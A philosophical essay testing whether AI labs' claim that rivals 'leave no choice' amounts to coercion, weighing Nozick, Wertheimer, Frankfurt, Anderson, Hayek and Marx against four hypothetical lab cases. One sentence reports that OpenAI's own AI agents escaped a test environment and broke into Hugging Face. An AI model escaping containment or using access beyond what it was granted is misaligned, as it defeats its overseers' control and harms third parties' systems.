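# Whether competitive market and strategic pressure counts as coercion

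## The claim that rivals leave no choice, and the terms needed to test it

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what someone does. A typical example is a robber who demands money at gunpoint, and nobody blames the victim for handing it over. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that back them, often describe their own position in similar terms. They grant that the technology is dangerous, and some would like to go more slowly, but they say their rivals leave them no choice. The pressure on a company is competitive, meaning that it expects to lose customers, investors or staff if it is slower or more careful than the others. The pressure on a state is strategic, meaning that it expects to lose security or power if a rival state gets ahead. Philosophers and judges have long argued about when pressure counts as coercion and what follows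 if it does, but they have mostly considered robbers and employers rather than AI laboratories.

On 8 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the claim in its usual form when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported his remarks in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, alongside pleas from AI researchers for somebody to slow the whole field.

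The other statement comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which gave up a pledge to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy committed the company to stop training any model past a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic explains the change in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful developers could no longer do safety research or work for the public good.

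### Three claims in one

Both statements run together claims that need separating, because different facts would prove them and different conclusions follow from them:

- "We would suffer if we stopped." The speaker expects a loss, whether of market share, funding, staff or national security.
- "It would happen anyway." Someone else would build the dangerous thing, so holding back would prevent nothing.
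- "It is better that we do it." Someone is going to lead, and the world does better if the leader is the speaker rather than a less careful or less democratic rival.

Only the claim "we would suffer if we stopped" is about pressure. If somebody offered to compensate a lab for every loss it would suffer by stopping, the pressure would be gone, but the lab could still say, just as truthfully, that others would build the system anyway and would build it worse. A lab can also be under pressure when nobody else would build the system. Its rivals might all stop as soon as it did, but stopping could still ruin it if, for example, it had borrowed heavily against next year's revenue.

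Some statements argue almost entirely from competitive pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the field. It does not argue that the employees' own companies ought to win. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone held back.

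Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, relied more on the argument that stopping would be futile. He told Time magazine, in an interview quoted by Firstpost, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Elon Musk went further, if Ethics Unwrapped reports him correctly, saying that as long as somebody is going to build AI of general human ability, he might as well try to be the first. He did not suggest in that remark that he would suffer by abstaining. Anthropic has made a version of the claim that "it is better that we do it", arguing that democracies rather than authoritarian regimes must lead in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

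The passage from Anthropic's policy is harder to classify. The claim that the weakest developers would set the pace is a version of "it would happen anyway", and the claim that the world would be less safe is a version of "it is better that we do it". The loss of the ability to do safety research looks like pressure because it would fall on Anthropic, but Anthropic counts it as a loss to the public, which makes it another reason to think the world is better off with the company still in the race. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Because the passage is a forecast, and mainly about everyone's safety, it is weaker evidence of pressure than the headlines about rivals "blazing ahead" might lead a reader to expect.

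The word "can't" also needs care, because the labs can stop, at least for a while and in part. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in the summer of 2026, after its own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations that its formal commitments do not cover. When labs say they can't stop, they mean that a long stop, made alone, would bring greater losses than they could accept. That may well be true, but nobody can assess it without knowing how large those losses would be.

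David Sacks, who chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, denies that the firms lack options. He said that companies which judge superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) too dangerous can simply agree not to build it, according to the Korean news report *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026). This is a stronger objection to a firm that says it has no way out than to one that says it cannot stop alone, which is what most of them say. Amodei also points out that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

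Bessent's premise about China is also open to dispute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and that American policy could provoke the race it assumes. However, Kanchwala, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reported in December 2026 that Chinese AI experts had rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures. Both accounts may be right, since declining to slow down is not the same as racing, but the refusal lends some support to the claim that "the Chinese won't pause". By 10 November, Bessent was more hopeful about cooperation. In a speech covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he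 expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

### Threat, justification and excuse

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply. Any other proposal is an offer, typically to make them better off if they agree. Philosophers call the situation against which "worse off" is measured the baseline. It is hard to decide what the baseline should be, and whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer can depend on that decision.

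Suppose a lab gives in to pressure and releases a model it has not tested properly. It might defend itself by offering a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason to think the act was not wrong in the circumstances. A ship's captain who throws cargo overboard to save the crew has one. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the person who did it is fully to blame, or to blame at all. On the usual view, a man who drives a getaway car with a gun at his neck has an excuse, since his act was wrong but few people would have refused.

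The captain's case fits the legal plea of necessity, which is that an act was the lesser evil. The driver's case fits duress, which is that a person committed an offence because someone else threatened death or serious injury. English courts also allow duress of circumstances, where the defendant faced such a danger but nobody ordered the offence, and they often blur it with necessity.

These pleas roughly match the three claims. "We would suffer if we stopped" can support an excuse, but it can hardly support a justification by itself, since a loss to one company does not show that the public should bear a risk. "It is better that we do it" is a justification, and if it is true, there is nothing to excuse. "It would happen anyway" is neither an excuse nor a justification. A getaway driver does not clear himself by showing that the gang had another driver waiting. The fact that someone else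 would have done the harm matters only when combined with another reason, such as that they would have done it more brutally.

A lab can consistently claim both that it acted rightly and that, if it did not, nobody could fairly have expected anything else. But each claim needs its own evidence. Accounts showing that a six-month delay would have bankrupted the company support the second claim by showing how hard the choice was. The first needs a different argument, such as that the world is better off with that company in the lead.

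In ordinary speech "excuse" often means a pretext. GovAI, a research institute, used the word this way in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, when it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy "as an excuse". In the stricter sense, an excuse is a real ground for lowering blame, and people inside the industry disagree about whether the labs have such a ground. Curi and colleagues reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving, saw OpenAI and Anthropic as caught in a race but still held that "neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but believed that Anthropic "is trying its best".

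### What the word is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion both as a technique that one agent uses on another and as a kind of reason why the other agent acts. A robbery involves both. Under competitive pressure, a company may have a reason that feels much like a robbery victim's, even though nobody has used such a technique on it. Kiener writes in *Coercion* that almost all theorists assume only a person or a group of people can coerce, not mere circumstances. If they are right, many cases of competition are not coercion. That would not by itself mean that the people in those cases are fully to blame, because calling something coercion serves more than one purpose.

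Calling pressure coercion may mean that it wrongs the person under pressure, that it lowers their blame for what they then do to others, or that it cancels their consent, so that a contract or permission does not bind them. Kiener illustrates the difference with a threat to break someone's window unless they kill a third person. The threat wrongs its target, which may be enough to call it coercion when the complaint is about interference, but it barely lowers the target's blame for the killing. If the demand is instead that the target sign a contract, the threat may also be too minor to cancel consent, partly because the target could refuse and claim compensation for the window afterwards.

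For this reason, according to Kiener, the legal theorist Mitchell Berman argued in 2002 that no single conception of coercion covers all these settings. Berman thinks the settings differ in kind. For example, whether the threat succeeded matters when assigning blame, because someone who never gave in has done nothing to be excused, but it does not matter when judging whether the threatener interfered wrongfully. Kimberly Ferzan thinks the same conditions apply in every setting, with more or less demanding thresholds. On either view, we can't say whether an AI company was coerced without specifying why we are asking.

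Thomas Hobbes held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and Thomas Aquinas thought that a person who acts from fear of violence still acts voluntarily. Few lawyers today would fully accept Hobbes's view of contracts. But both men saw that a frightened person still chooses, so a board of directors that describes a decision as forced may still have chosen it.

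### Four cases

Real disputes mix many kinds of pressure, so it helps to use cases that vary one or two things at a time. In each, Lab A has built a powerful new model and wants six more months of safety testing before releasing it.

1. Lab B is careful and lawful, makes no demand of A, and will be ready sooner.
2. Lab B is just as lawful and just as silent, but reckless about safety.
3. Lab B threatens to sabotage A's data centre unless A gives up its project.
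4. A funder will withhold its next payment unless A releases the model by a set date.

Suppose A would lose as much business to the careful rival as to the reckless one. Then the pressure on A is the same in both cases, and if pressure excuses skipping the tests, it excuses A equally. But unless B is reckless, A can hardly justify skipping them by arguing that the world needs A to release its model first. Even if B is reckless, A would have to show that its untested model is safer than whatever B releases, and that releasing it would change what B does or how many people use B's model. People who feel that the reckless rival "forces" A's hand more may be responding to this justification rather than to any difference in force.

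Unlike the two silent rivals, the saboteur and the funder each make a demand with a penalty attached. Sabotage is plainly unlawful. A funder may often lawfully withhold its money, and whether its condition is a threat or an offer could depend on whether it already owed A the payment.

In the sabotage case, B demands that A stop its project. If A stops, B has coerced it in the most ordinary sense, and any undertaking A signed in the process may not bind it. If A instead rushes the model out untested before B can strike, it acts because of the threat but does not do what B demanded, so on the usual view B did not coerce A into releasing the model. B has still wronged A by making the threat, at least on the view that a threat can be wrong even if it fails. Whether the threat makes A less to blame for harm its untested model does to the public is a separate question. The broken window case is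 a reason for caution here, because although a data centre is worth far more than a window, the harm to others could also be far greater. The same threat may therefore count as coercion in A's complaint against B but not in the public's complaint against A.

Consent matters most in A's dealings with the funder. A may have signed an agreement to release by the set date, and may later want to argue that the agreement is not binding because A could not afford to refuse. Even if that argument succeeded against the funder, it would not settle what A owes to the people whom a hasty release puts at risk.

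Most of this also applies to governments, with a rival state's lawful research programme replacing Lab B's and strategic pressure replacing competitive pressure.

Philosophical arguments, court rulings, state practice and surveys of how people use the word "coercion" bear on what it means and what should follow from it. Company records, models of races and experiments on them bear on the factual questions of how large the loss from stopping would be, who would impose it, and whether rivals would continue if one party stopped.

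## Whether a rival's lawful development is a threat

Most recent theories of coercion descend from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick tried to list the conditions that hold when, and only when, one person coerces another by threats. A robber meets all of them, while a competitor that releases a good product first meets only some, though more than one might expect. The conditions the competitor doesn't meet show what AI companies leave out when they say that rivals force them to act.

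### Nozick's conditions

Nozick began with a list by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré and amended it as he found counterexamples. A 2026 course handout, *Coercion: Nozick*, sets out where he ended up. Slightly simplified, one party coerces another into not doing something if and only if:

1. The coercer knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if the target does it.
2. That consequence makes doing it substantially less attractive to the target.
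3. Part of the coercer's reason for settling on the consequence is that it makes doing it worse for the target.
4. The target does not do it.
5. Part of the target's reason is to avoid the consequence, or to make it less likely.
6. The target knows that the coercer has made a threat.
7. The target would be worse off doing it and suffering the consequence than complying.

Several of these conditions rule out cases that are not coercion. The target has to know about the threat. Suppose a man hears "One more step, and you are dead!" and stops because he has noticed a loose rock overhead and takes the shout for a warning. He is only being careful, even if the shouter meant to shoot him. The consequence itself also has to be part of the target's reason for complying, because someone might obey a threat purely to avoid upsetting the person who made it. And a man who tells a talkative friend that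 he will turn his hearing aid off at the next word does not coerce the friend into silence, because talking to someone who can't hear is no worse for the friend than keeping quiet.

Someone can coerce a person without hoping that person will obey. In one of the handout's examples, a gunman has bet that his victim will refuse to pay, and he wants to win. If the victim pays, the gunman has still coerced him, provided that he planned to shoot him for refusing partly to make refusal worse.

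In the case of the careful rival, Lab A gives up its six months of testing. Lab B's launch makes the testing much less attractive, A abandons it to keep its customers, and A would be worse off if it went ahead with the testing. So every condition on the list that concerns A's own situation is met, except knowing about a threat. The unmet conditions fail because B has not threatened anybody, which leaves no threat for A to know about, and because B did not choose its launch date to make testing less attractive to A.

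In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and the Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson (2008) sorts Nozick's conditions for coercion by whether they concern the coercer or the target, and complains that the account relies almost entirely on those about the target. If Anderson is right, this helps explain why competition feels like coercion. A manager who looks only at her own company's options will find them much like a robbery victim's. She understands her own position, but her description leaves out the robber's side of a robbery.

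A threat makes the threatener's action depend on what the target does. A robber shoots if the victim keeps the money and not otherwise. Lab B, by contrast, will launch when it is ready, whatever Lab A decides. Lab A can reduce the harm to itself by releasing early, but doing so won't prevent B's launch.

B also lacks a coercer's motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond thinks a coercive threat is distinctive in that someone proposes to do something because the target does not want it done. B would launch even if A were delighted. A commercial rival would usually prefer A to take its full six months, since B would then have the market to itself for longer.

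Public announcements complicate this a little. Nozick imagined an employer who says before a union vote that he will close the business if the union wins. If he would rather stay open in that case, or does not care either way, and commits himself to closing in order to sway the vote, he is threatening his workers. If he would close in that case anyway and is just telling them so, he is warning them. The handout marks as disputed the case of an employer who would close anyway but says so to sway the vote. A lab that publishes its launch date hoping to rattle its competitors is at most like this last employer, and its launch does not depend on what they do.

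To make a real threat, B would have to commit itself to something it would not otherwise do. A government with no wish to build a dangerous system could plausibly do this, by trying to deter its rival with an announcement that it will build one if the rival does. That meets Nozick's conditions for a threat, but it presses the rival to hold back, whereas the governments and companies that complain of pressure say they are being pushed to hurry.

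### Predictive and moral baselines

Nozick still had to explain what makes a proposal a threat rather than an offer. He compared the proposal with the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what we predict or what we think people owe us. His best-known example shows the difference. An owner beats his slave every day, regardless of what the slave has done. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task.

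The owner's proposal is an offer on a predictive baseline, because the slave would otherwise have had his usual beating, but a threat on a moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all. Most people think the slave acts under threat. Nozick agreed, and proposed that when the baselines conflict we should use the one the recipient prefers.

The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should matter only when the baselines conflict, and wanted it to decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that workers would prefer to be paid for nothing and customers would prefer free electricity, so under Gorr's rule dismissals and disconnections seem to count as coercion. The rule would also let AI companies call competition coercive, since any lab would prefer to have no competitors and every competitor leaves it worse off than it would be with none.

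The careful rival does not threaten A under either of Nozick's own baselines. In an industry with several capable labs, it is normal for another lab to launch first. A also has no right to keep its customers, who may buy from whomever they like, or to keep B out of the market, so B takes nothing that A is entitled to. Even if B's launch came as a complete surprise and left A far worse off than anyone had predicted, this would be bad luck for A rather than a threat, because B has proposed nothing.

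The funder does make a proposal, so whether it is threatening A depends on the baseline. Suppose the contract obliges the funder to pay A unconditionally in March, and in February the funder says it will pay only if A releases the model. This is a threat on either baseline. If the contract always made the payment depend on the release date, the funder is only enforcing it. If the money is new, the funder is making an offer.

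It is harder to classify a funder that has paid every quarter for years and now adds the condition, because A could reasonably have predicted the payment but was not entitled to it. Nozick gives a similar example, in which a drug dealer refuses to supply a regular, addicted customer unless the customer beats somebody up. The customer would rather have the usual arrangement, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat. According to the handout, however, the dealer has merely changed the terms of his offer, like a shop that raises the price of bread. That seems right about bread, but the comparison is less convincing for an addict, or for a lab that has hired hundreds of people because it expected the usual payment.

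### Wertheimer's two-part test

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer made the moral baseline central to his theory. He drew on American and other common-law reasoning about contracts, crimes, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical treatment, and concluded that a proposal is coercive when it meets two conditions. First, refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means that the proposal threatens to violate their rights. Second, the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

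The test of reasonable choice is also moral. Kiener requires that a person be morally entitled to surrender. You may be entitled to damage a car if someone will otherwise cut off your arm, but not to kill a person to save your flowers from being trampled.

Wertheimer thought that different purposes call for different baselines. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout from the same course, lists a third, the phenomenological baseline, which depends on how the recipient sees the proposal. It might explain why executives sincerely say they feel threatened. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer's analysis calls for a moral baseline when we ask whether coercion is wrongful or changes the target's responsibility. Those are the questions that matter when a lab asks the public not to blame it.

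The table applies both theories to the four cases.

| Case | Nozick: does B or the funder threaten A? | Wertheimer: would refusing leave A worse off than it ought to be? | Wertheimer: does A have no reasonable choice but to give in? | Coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rival | No | No, and there is nothing to refuse | There is nothing to give in to | No |
| Reckless rival | No | B may wrong A, but there is nothing to refuse | There is nothing to give in to | No |
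| Saboteur | Yes | Yes | Yes, if A cannot protect the data centre | Yes, if A gives up its project |
| Funder | Yes, if it departs from what it owes or usually pays | Only if it owes A the payment | Depends on whether A can find money elsewhere | Depends on what the funder owes A |

Nozick's and Wertheimer's theories differ on the funder that has always paid A without having to. Nozick uses the baseline A prefers, which is continued payment, so the funder is making a threat. For Wertheimer, the funder is free to stop paying, so it is making an offer, however unwelcome. Kiener describes a stricter group of moralized accounts, under which a proposal can also be coercive if it ties a legitimate act to an improper demand, such as a threat to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. On those accounts, a funder that owes A nothing might still coerce it by using money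 to get an untested model released. Contract law has its own rules for lawful threats of this kind.

### The reckless rival

A has a real grievance against the reckless rival. Suppose B is about to release a powerful model with almost no testing, and no law forbids it. A's defender could argue that recklessness on this scale wrongs everyone it endangers, including A's own staff and owners. In that case, B leaves A worse off than A ought to be. If A will also go bankrupt unless it releases its own model early, it has no reasonable choice, and the case seems to pass both of Wertheimer's tests.

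Even if exposing people to a risk wrongs them when no harm follows, which philosophers dispute, the argument does not show that B coerces A, because B is not asking A for anything. Wertheimer's tests apply to proposals and concern what will happen to the recipient who refuses. B's model will be equally dangerous whether or not A releases its own. Similarly, a factory that poisons a river wrongs the brewery downstream and may put it out of business, but it does not coerce the brewer into selling bad beer.

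If B were reckless partly because it wanted testing to become unaffordable, so that A would give it up and stop making B look bad, B would meet Nozick's condition about the coercer's reasons. It still would not have made a threat unless its recklessness depended on what A did. If B told A that it would keep releasing untested models until A stopped lobbying for a testing law, that would be a threat, and a wrongful one, because B has no right to endanger people to win an argument. But the threat would not excuse A for skipping its own tests, because B demanded only that A stop lobbying.

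A second difficulty is that the danger from B's model wrongs A, but the loss of customers pushes A to skip its tests, and a careful rival would cause that loss too. A better defence of A is that B's lead is itself unfair, because B got it by cutting corners. A clean cyclist who loses to doped ones has lost something by their cheating, and it would be odd to tell her that she was never entitled to the medal. Perhaps a careful lab is similarly entitled not to lose customers to labs that save time by endangering the public.

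This seems to me the best version of the argument, and it does place B below the moral baseline in a way that connects to A's loss. But a cyclist who starts doping in response cheats the remaining clean riders, who have done nothing to her. A lab that skips its tests likewise cheats any lab that is still testing, and it also endangers people who were never competing. If releasing an inadequately tested model wrongs everyone it endangers, then A's release does too, and A cannot use this premise to complain about B while exempting itself.

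If lab B's recklessness coerced lab A, A's recklessness would also coerce B. Two parties can coerce each other, as when two gunmen hold each other at gunpoint. But each lab could then cite the other as its excuse, and the public would have nobody to blame for a danger that both were creating.

A's defender could reply in several ways. One is to say that A's model is safer than B's even without the last six months of testing, so the premise condemns only B. This could be true, because there may be a level of risk above which releasing a model wrongs people, and B's model may be above that level while A's is below it. But then A did nothing wrong by releasing early and doesn't need to claim that anyone made it do so. If A's model is also above that level, A still wrongs people by releasing it, though less seriously than B does.

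A might also reply that B started the race. Who moved first matters to what A and B owe each other, and it may affect how much each contributed to the race, but it matters much less to the public. Someone who fires back at an attacker through a crowd has to justify endangering the crowd, and the fact that the attacker shot first only justifies endangering the attacker. Rivals also tend to disagree about who started it.

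The defender might instead concede that A's release endangers people but say that A was entitled to give in, as someone may damage a car to save an arm. This could work if the extra danger were slight and A's loss severe. But if the model might do catastrophic harm, the case looks more like the flowers example, because even bankruptcy does not justify putting many lives at serious risk. The reply also fits awkwardly with Wertheimer's theory, at least as Kiener explains it, because someone counts as coerced only if they were entitled to give in. A would have to show that its release was permissible before it could claim coercion, so it could not use the claim of coercion to show that.

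None of this shows that B is blameless. If reckless development wrongs people, A may say so publicly, ask governments to stop it, and perhaps demand compensation for the customers A lost by testing properly. A can do all of this while continuing to test.

### Accounts that do without the moral test

Under Wertheimer's test, the careful rival does not coerce, largely because it does nothing wrong. The main objection to moralized accounts of coercion is that blameless conduct can also be coercive, and if that is right, doing nothing wrong is a poor defence. For example, a police officer who tells an armed robber to drop his gun or be shot seems to coerce him, much as the robber was coercing his victim, even though the officer is in the right.

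In his 2008 paper, Anderson considers what a moralized theorist could say about the officer. The theorist could say that the threat is wrong in some respect, though justified overall. Anderson replies that people don't usually think threats made to defend others are wrong even in that qualified sense. The theorist could instead say that the officer does not coerce the robber at all. But states claim the right to stop private groups from enforcing even noble aims by force, and Anderson argues that we need a word for the method that robbers, police and well-meaning vigilantes share.

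I think the moralized theorist's best reply is a less demanding view that Kiener mentions, on which a threat can coerce if it proposes the kind of act that normally wrongs people, even if it wouldn't wrong anyone this time. Shooting people normally wrongs them and selling them software doesn't, so the officer coerces and the careful rival still doesn't. Anyone who accepts Anderson's conclusion instead has to accept that a regulator who threatens to close A unless it finishes its tests is coercing A for a good reason. The labs complain that competition coerces them into going faster, so if Anderson is right, coercion could also be the remedy for that pressure.

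In a 1973 essay, Harry Frankfurt focused on the will of the person who receives a proposal rather than on the proposal itself. For Frankfurt, a victim who hands over a wallet because it is the sensible thing to do has still made a choice and is responsible for it. Coercion requires a motive that the victim cannot control and does not want to act on. The handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* gives the example of a man so terrified of bees that the threat of one sting would make him do something he knows is worse than being stung.

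Frankfurt's account offers companies even less than Wertheimer's does. Frankfurt did not think it mattered where the pressure came from. He compared a traveller who avoids the left fork in a road because someone will start an avalanche there with one who avoids it because an avalanche will come down naturally, and he saw no reason to think that either acted more freely than the other. A rival that demands nothing might therefore take away A's freedom as effectively as a gunman, but only if A's motive for giving in is irresistible. A board that reads the revenue forecasts, asks what a delay would cost and votes for early release is behaving like the sensible robbery victim, and Frankfurt would hold it responsible. He would probably say the same if the board had calmly given in to the saboteur.

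Frankfurt also proposed another baseline, which compares what happens if the proposer intervenes with what would have happened otherwise. A might apply it by imagining a world without Lab B, in which A would have the whole market. But this baseline is for judging proposals, and the careful rival makes none. It is more relevant to the funder. Frankfurt held that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat if they badly need it, can't readily get it elsewhere, and must meet an improper condition to receive it, such as doing something wrong. A funder that will save A from bankruptcy only if A releases a dangerous model could fit that description even if it owes A nothing.

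Joel Feinberg, writing in 1986, also avoided moral baselines and looked at how much pressure a proposal puts on someone. In his best-known case, a woman's child will die without an operation she can't afford, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if she has sex with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill, and his offer gives the mother a new option. Feinberg still called it coercive, because it leaves her to choose between two evils. David Zimmerman would call the offer coercive only if the millionaire had blocked a better alternative.

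The case counts against the funder, since A could be in the mother's position if only one investor were willing to rescue it. It does not clearly count against the silent rivals. Feinberg had earlier required that a coercer actively take control of the target's options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes point out that the millionaire case seems to weaken or abandon this requirement. But the millionaire still sets terms, because he makes paying for the operation depend on what the mother does. B offers no such terms. Stevens, in *Coercive Offers*, also denies that coercion requires a threat, but he does so by arguing that some offers coerce, and the silent rivals make no offers.

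One could drop the requirement that coercion involve a proposal and count any strong enough pressure as coercion, whatever its source. A could then conclude that it was coerced, but "coercion" would no longer refer to anything B had done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Feinberg's emphasis on felt pressure already has odd results. Someone terrified of being patted on the back could count as coerced by the threat of a pat, and a sufficiently tempting offer would also be coercive.

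*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) starts from the coercer's power instead. On this account, someone coerces by building up or drawing on a large advantage in power and using it to restrict what another person can do, typically by force or the threat of it. We can tell that this is happening without making a moral judgment. Handcuffing someone counts as coercion, though most accounts since Nozick have left out direct force. (Anderson also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion, so he has a stake in its criticisms of rival accounts.)

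Anderson's account explains the saboteur's threat in more detail than Nozick's list does. Anderson asks why a car's owner would pay someone who threatens to smash it with a sledgehammer, whether the owner could instead lock it in a garage, hit back or call the police, and what the other man would gain by carrying out the threat. For Lab A, the answers might depend on whether it can move its work to another site, and whether B is a local firm or operates under the protection of a foreign government. Anderson also notes that carrying out a threat after the victim has refused often harms the person who made it and gains them nothing, which makes many threats hard to believe. A threat of sabotage is more believable than most because B wants A's project to stop and wrecking the data centre would stop it, though at greater risk to B than if A gave in.

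In the funder's case, Anderson would ask how many other investors there are. Refusing to trade with someone is usually an inconvenience, but it can be coercive when one party, or a few acting together, controls something the other cannot do without. He gives banking and credit as examples. A lab with only one possible backer may therefore be in that backer's power, while a lab that could raise the same money from ten other investors is not in anyone's.

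The silent rivals come closer to coercion on Anderson's account than on any of the others, because he does not require a demand, though he does require an aim. He discusses William Edmundson's example of a "98-pound weakling" who builds up his muscles until the local bully leaves him alone. The bully changes his behaviour because someone else became stronger, just as A changes its plans because B has a better model. Anderson says we need not call this coercion, since the weakling's new strength is only defensive and he is not trying to disable the bully. Neither the careful rival nor the reckless one is trying to disable A, however little the reckless one cares about the damage it might do.

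A rival might coerce A without saying anything in a different case. Suppose B bought up nearly all the advanced chips on the market, far more than it could use, so that nobody else could train a large model. B would have made no demand and might have broken no law, but it would be using its wealth to take away most of what A could do. Anderson's account could well count that as coercion. The chip shortage would also slow A down, so it would not explain why A skipped its tests.

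The aim is harder to establish when the rivals are governments. A state might develop AI to protect its own networks or to be able to shut down another state's power grid and air defences, and much of the research would be the same. Anderson accepts that defence can shade into attack, and thinks the difference depends on what the stronger party intends and is prepared to do. A rival government may have to decide how to respond before it knows either.

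## Whether a market can coerce

A company that falls behind usually loses business because thousands of customers, investors and job applicants each choose what suits them, not because of one rival's decision. Most of these people have never thought about the company's safety tests. So even if no single competitor coerces Lab A, the market as a whole might. Economists and philosophers have argued about whether markets can coerce since the nineteenth century, mostly by considering workers who must take a bad job or go hungry. Much of their disagreement is about whether coercion requires someone to intend it.

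### Compulsion that serves nobody's purpose

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek defined freedom as the absence of coercion. He said coercion occurs when "one man's actions are made to serve another man's will", for the other man's purpose and not his own. As Hamowy notes in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, Hayek added that coercion can occur only where the victim still has alternatives. The victim chooses, but the coercer has arranged the options so that the least bad one serves the coercer.

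Hayek did not count a drought or a fall in the price of coffee as coercion, because either can ruin a farmer without making her serve anyone's ends. In a passage that appears in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, he argued that even someone who accepts a distasteful job at very low pay to avoid starvation may not be coerced by anyone. He thought the worker is coerced only if the person who caused the predicament aimed to make the worker serve his ends. Otherwise, Hayek thought, the predicament affects the worker's freedom in the same way a natural disaster would.

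On this view, neither silent rival coerces Lab A, because A's early release doesn't serve either rival's purposes. The saboteur does coerce A if A gives up its project.

Hayek thought a monopolist could coerce people only if he could "withhold an indispensable supply". He imagined people who settle at an oasis, expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, and then find, perhaps because a second spring has dried up, that they must do whatever the owner of the remaining spring demands or die. He called this a clear case of coercion. A famous painter who charges an enormous fee doesn't coerce anyone, since people can live without a portrait.

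The exception fits awkwardly with the rest of Hayek's theory, because the owner did nothing to dry up the second spring and may want only money, as any seller does. Hayek seems to have moved from asking whose purpose an action serves to asking how badly somebody needs something. He replied to Hamowy's criticism in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* that he had not meant to call it coercion whenever one person changes another's surroundings to induce a helpful act, as ordinary employers and investors do every day. Murray Rothbard, a more radical libertarian, thought the definition hopelessly vague. In a chapter published by Mises Daily, he limited coercion to physical violence, or the threat of it, against people or their just property. By that standard, only the saboteur coerces anyone in the four cases, whatever price the owner of the spring charges.

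Lab A's only possible backer would have similar power, as it would on Anderson's account. But the settlers would die without water, whereas Lab A would only go out of business. Hayek also allowed for services that are crucial to preserving what a person most values, and a lab might say that it most values its place at the frontier. That would be an odd basis for a complaint, because it would mean that the more a lab wanted to win, the more easily its suppliers could coerce it.

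Hayek accepted that competition compels people. In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", he said that people who make their living in the market must either imitate the more successful or lose some or all of their income. The English version that DBx (2017) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day* calls this "a kind of impersonal compulsion", while another translation has "impersonal coercion". Hayek published the lecture in German, in which the noun *Zwang* can mean either, so we can infer little about his theory from the translators' choice of noun. The word "impersonal" matters more because it keeps competition outside his 1960 definition of coercion.

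He meant the remark as praise, because he thought competition gets people to change their ways when no instruction or command could. This is a good defence if the winning methods are better. But a lab has to copy whatever attracts customers, and that could include skipping the tests, because customers may not notice that a model is dangerous or may not be the people in danger.

Karl Marx had used the same German word a century earlier. He wrote in *Capital* (1867) that under free competition the laws of capitalist production "confront the individual capitalist as a coercive force external to him". This claim about capitalists fits AI companies, which have investors and data centres, better than his claims about workers, who have nothing to sell but their labour.

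Marx illustrated how the pressure arises with a factory that makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each contains sixpence worth of materials and sixpence worth of new labour, and sells for a shilling, or twelve pence. One owner then finds a way to make 24 a day. Each of his articles contains only threepence of labour, so on Marx's theory it is worth ninepence. He can charge tenpence, undercut everyone else and still make an extra penny on each. His competitors must adopt the method or lose their customers, and once they all have, the extra penny disappears. The mechanism requires only that somebody finds a cheaper or faster method and that customers switch, so one can accept it without accepting Marx's theory of value.

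The method can be harmful. Marx thought that kind and cruel owners alike shortened their workers' lives through overwork, and would continue "unless society forces" them to stop. He noted in a footnote that in 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, had petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. The firms deplored the long hours but said that no agreement among manufacturers could end them. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the next year. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar request to the US government.

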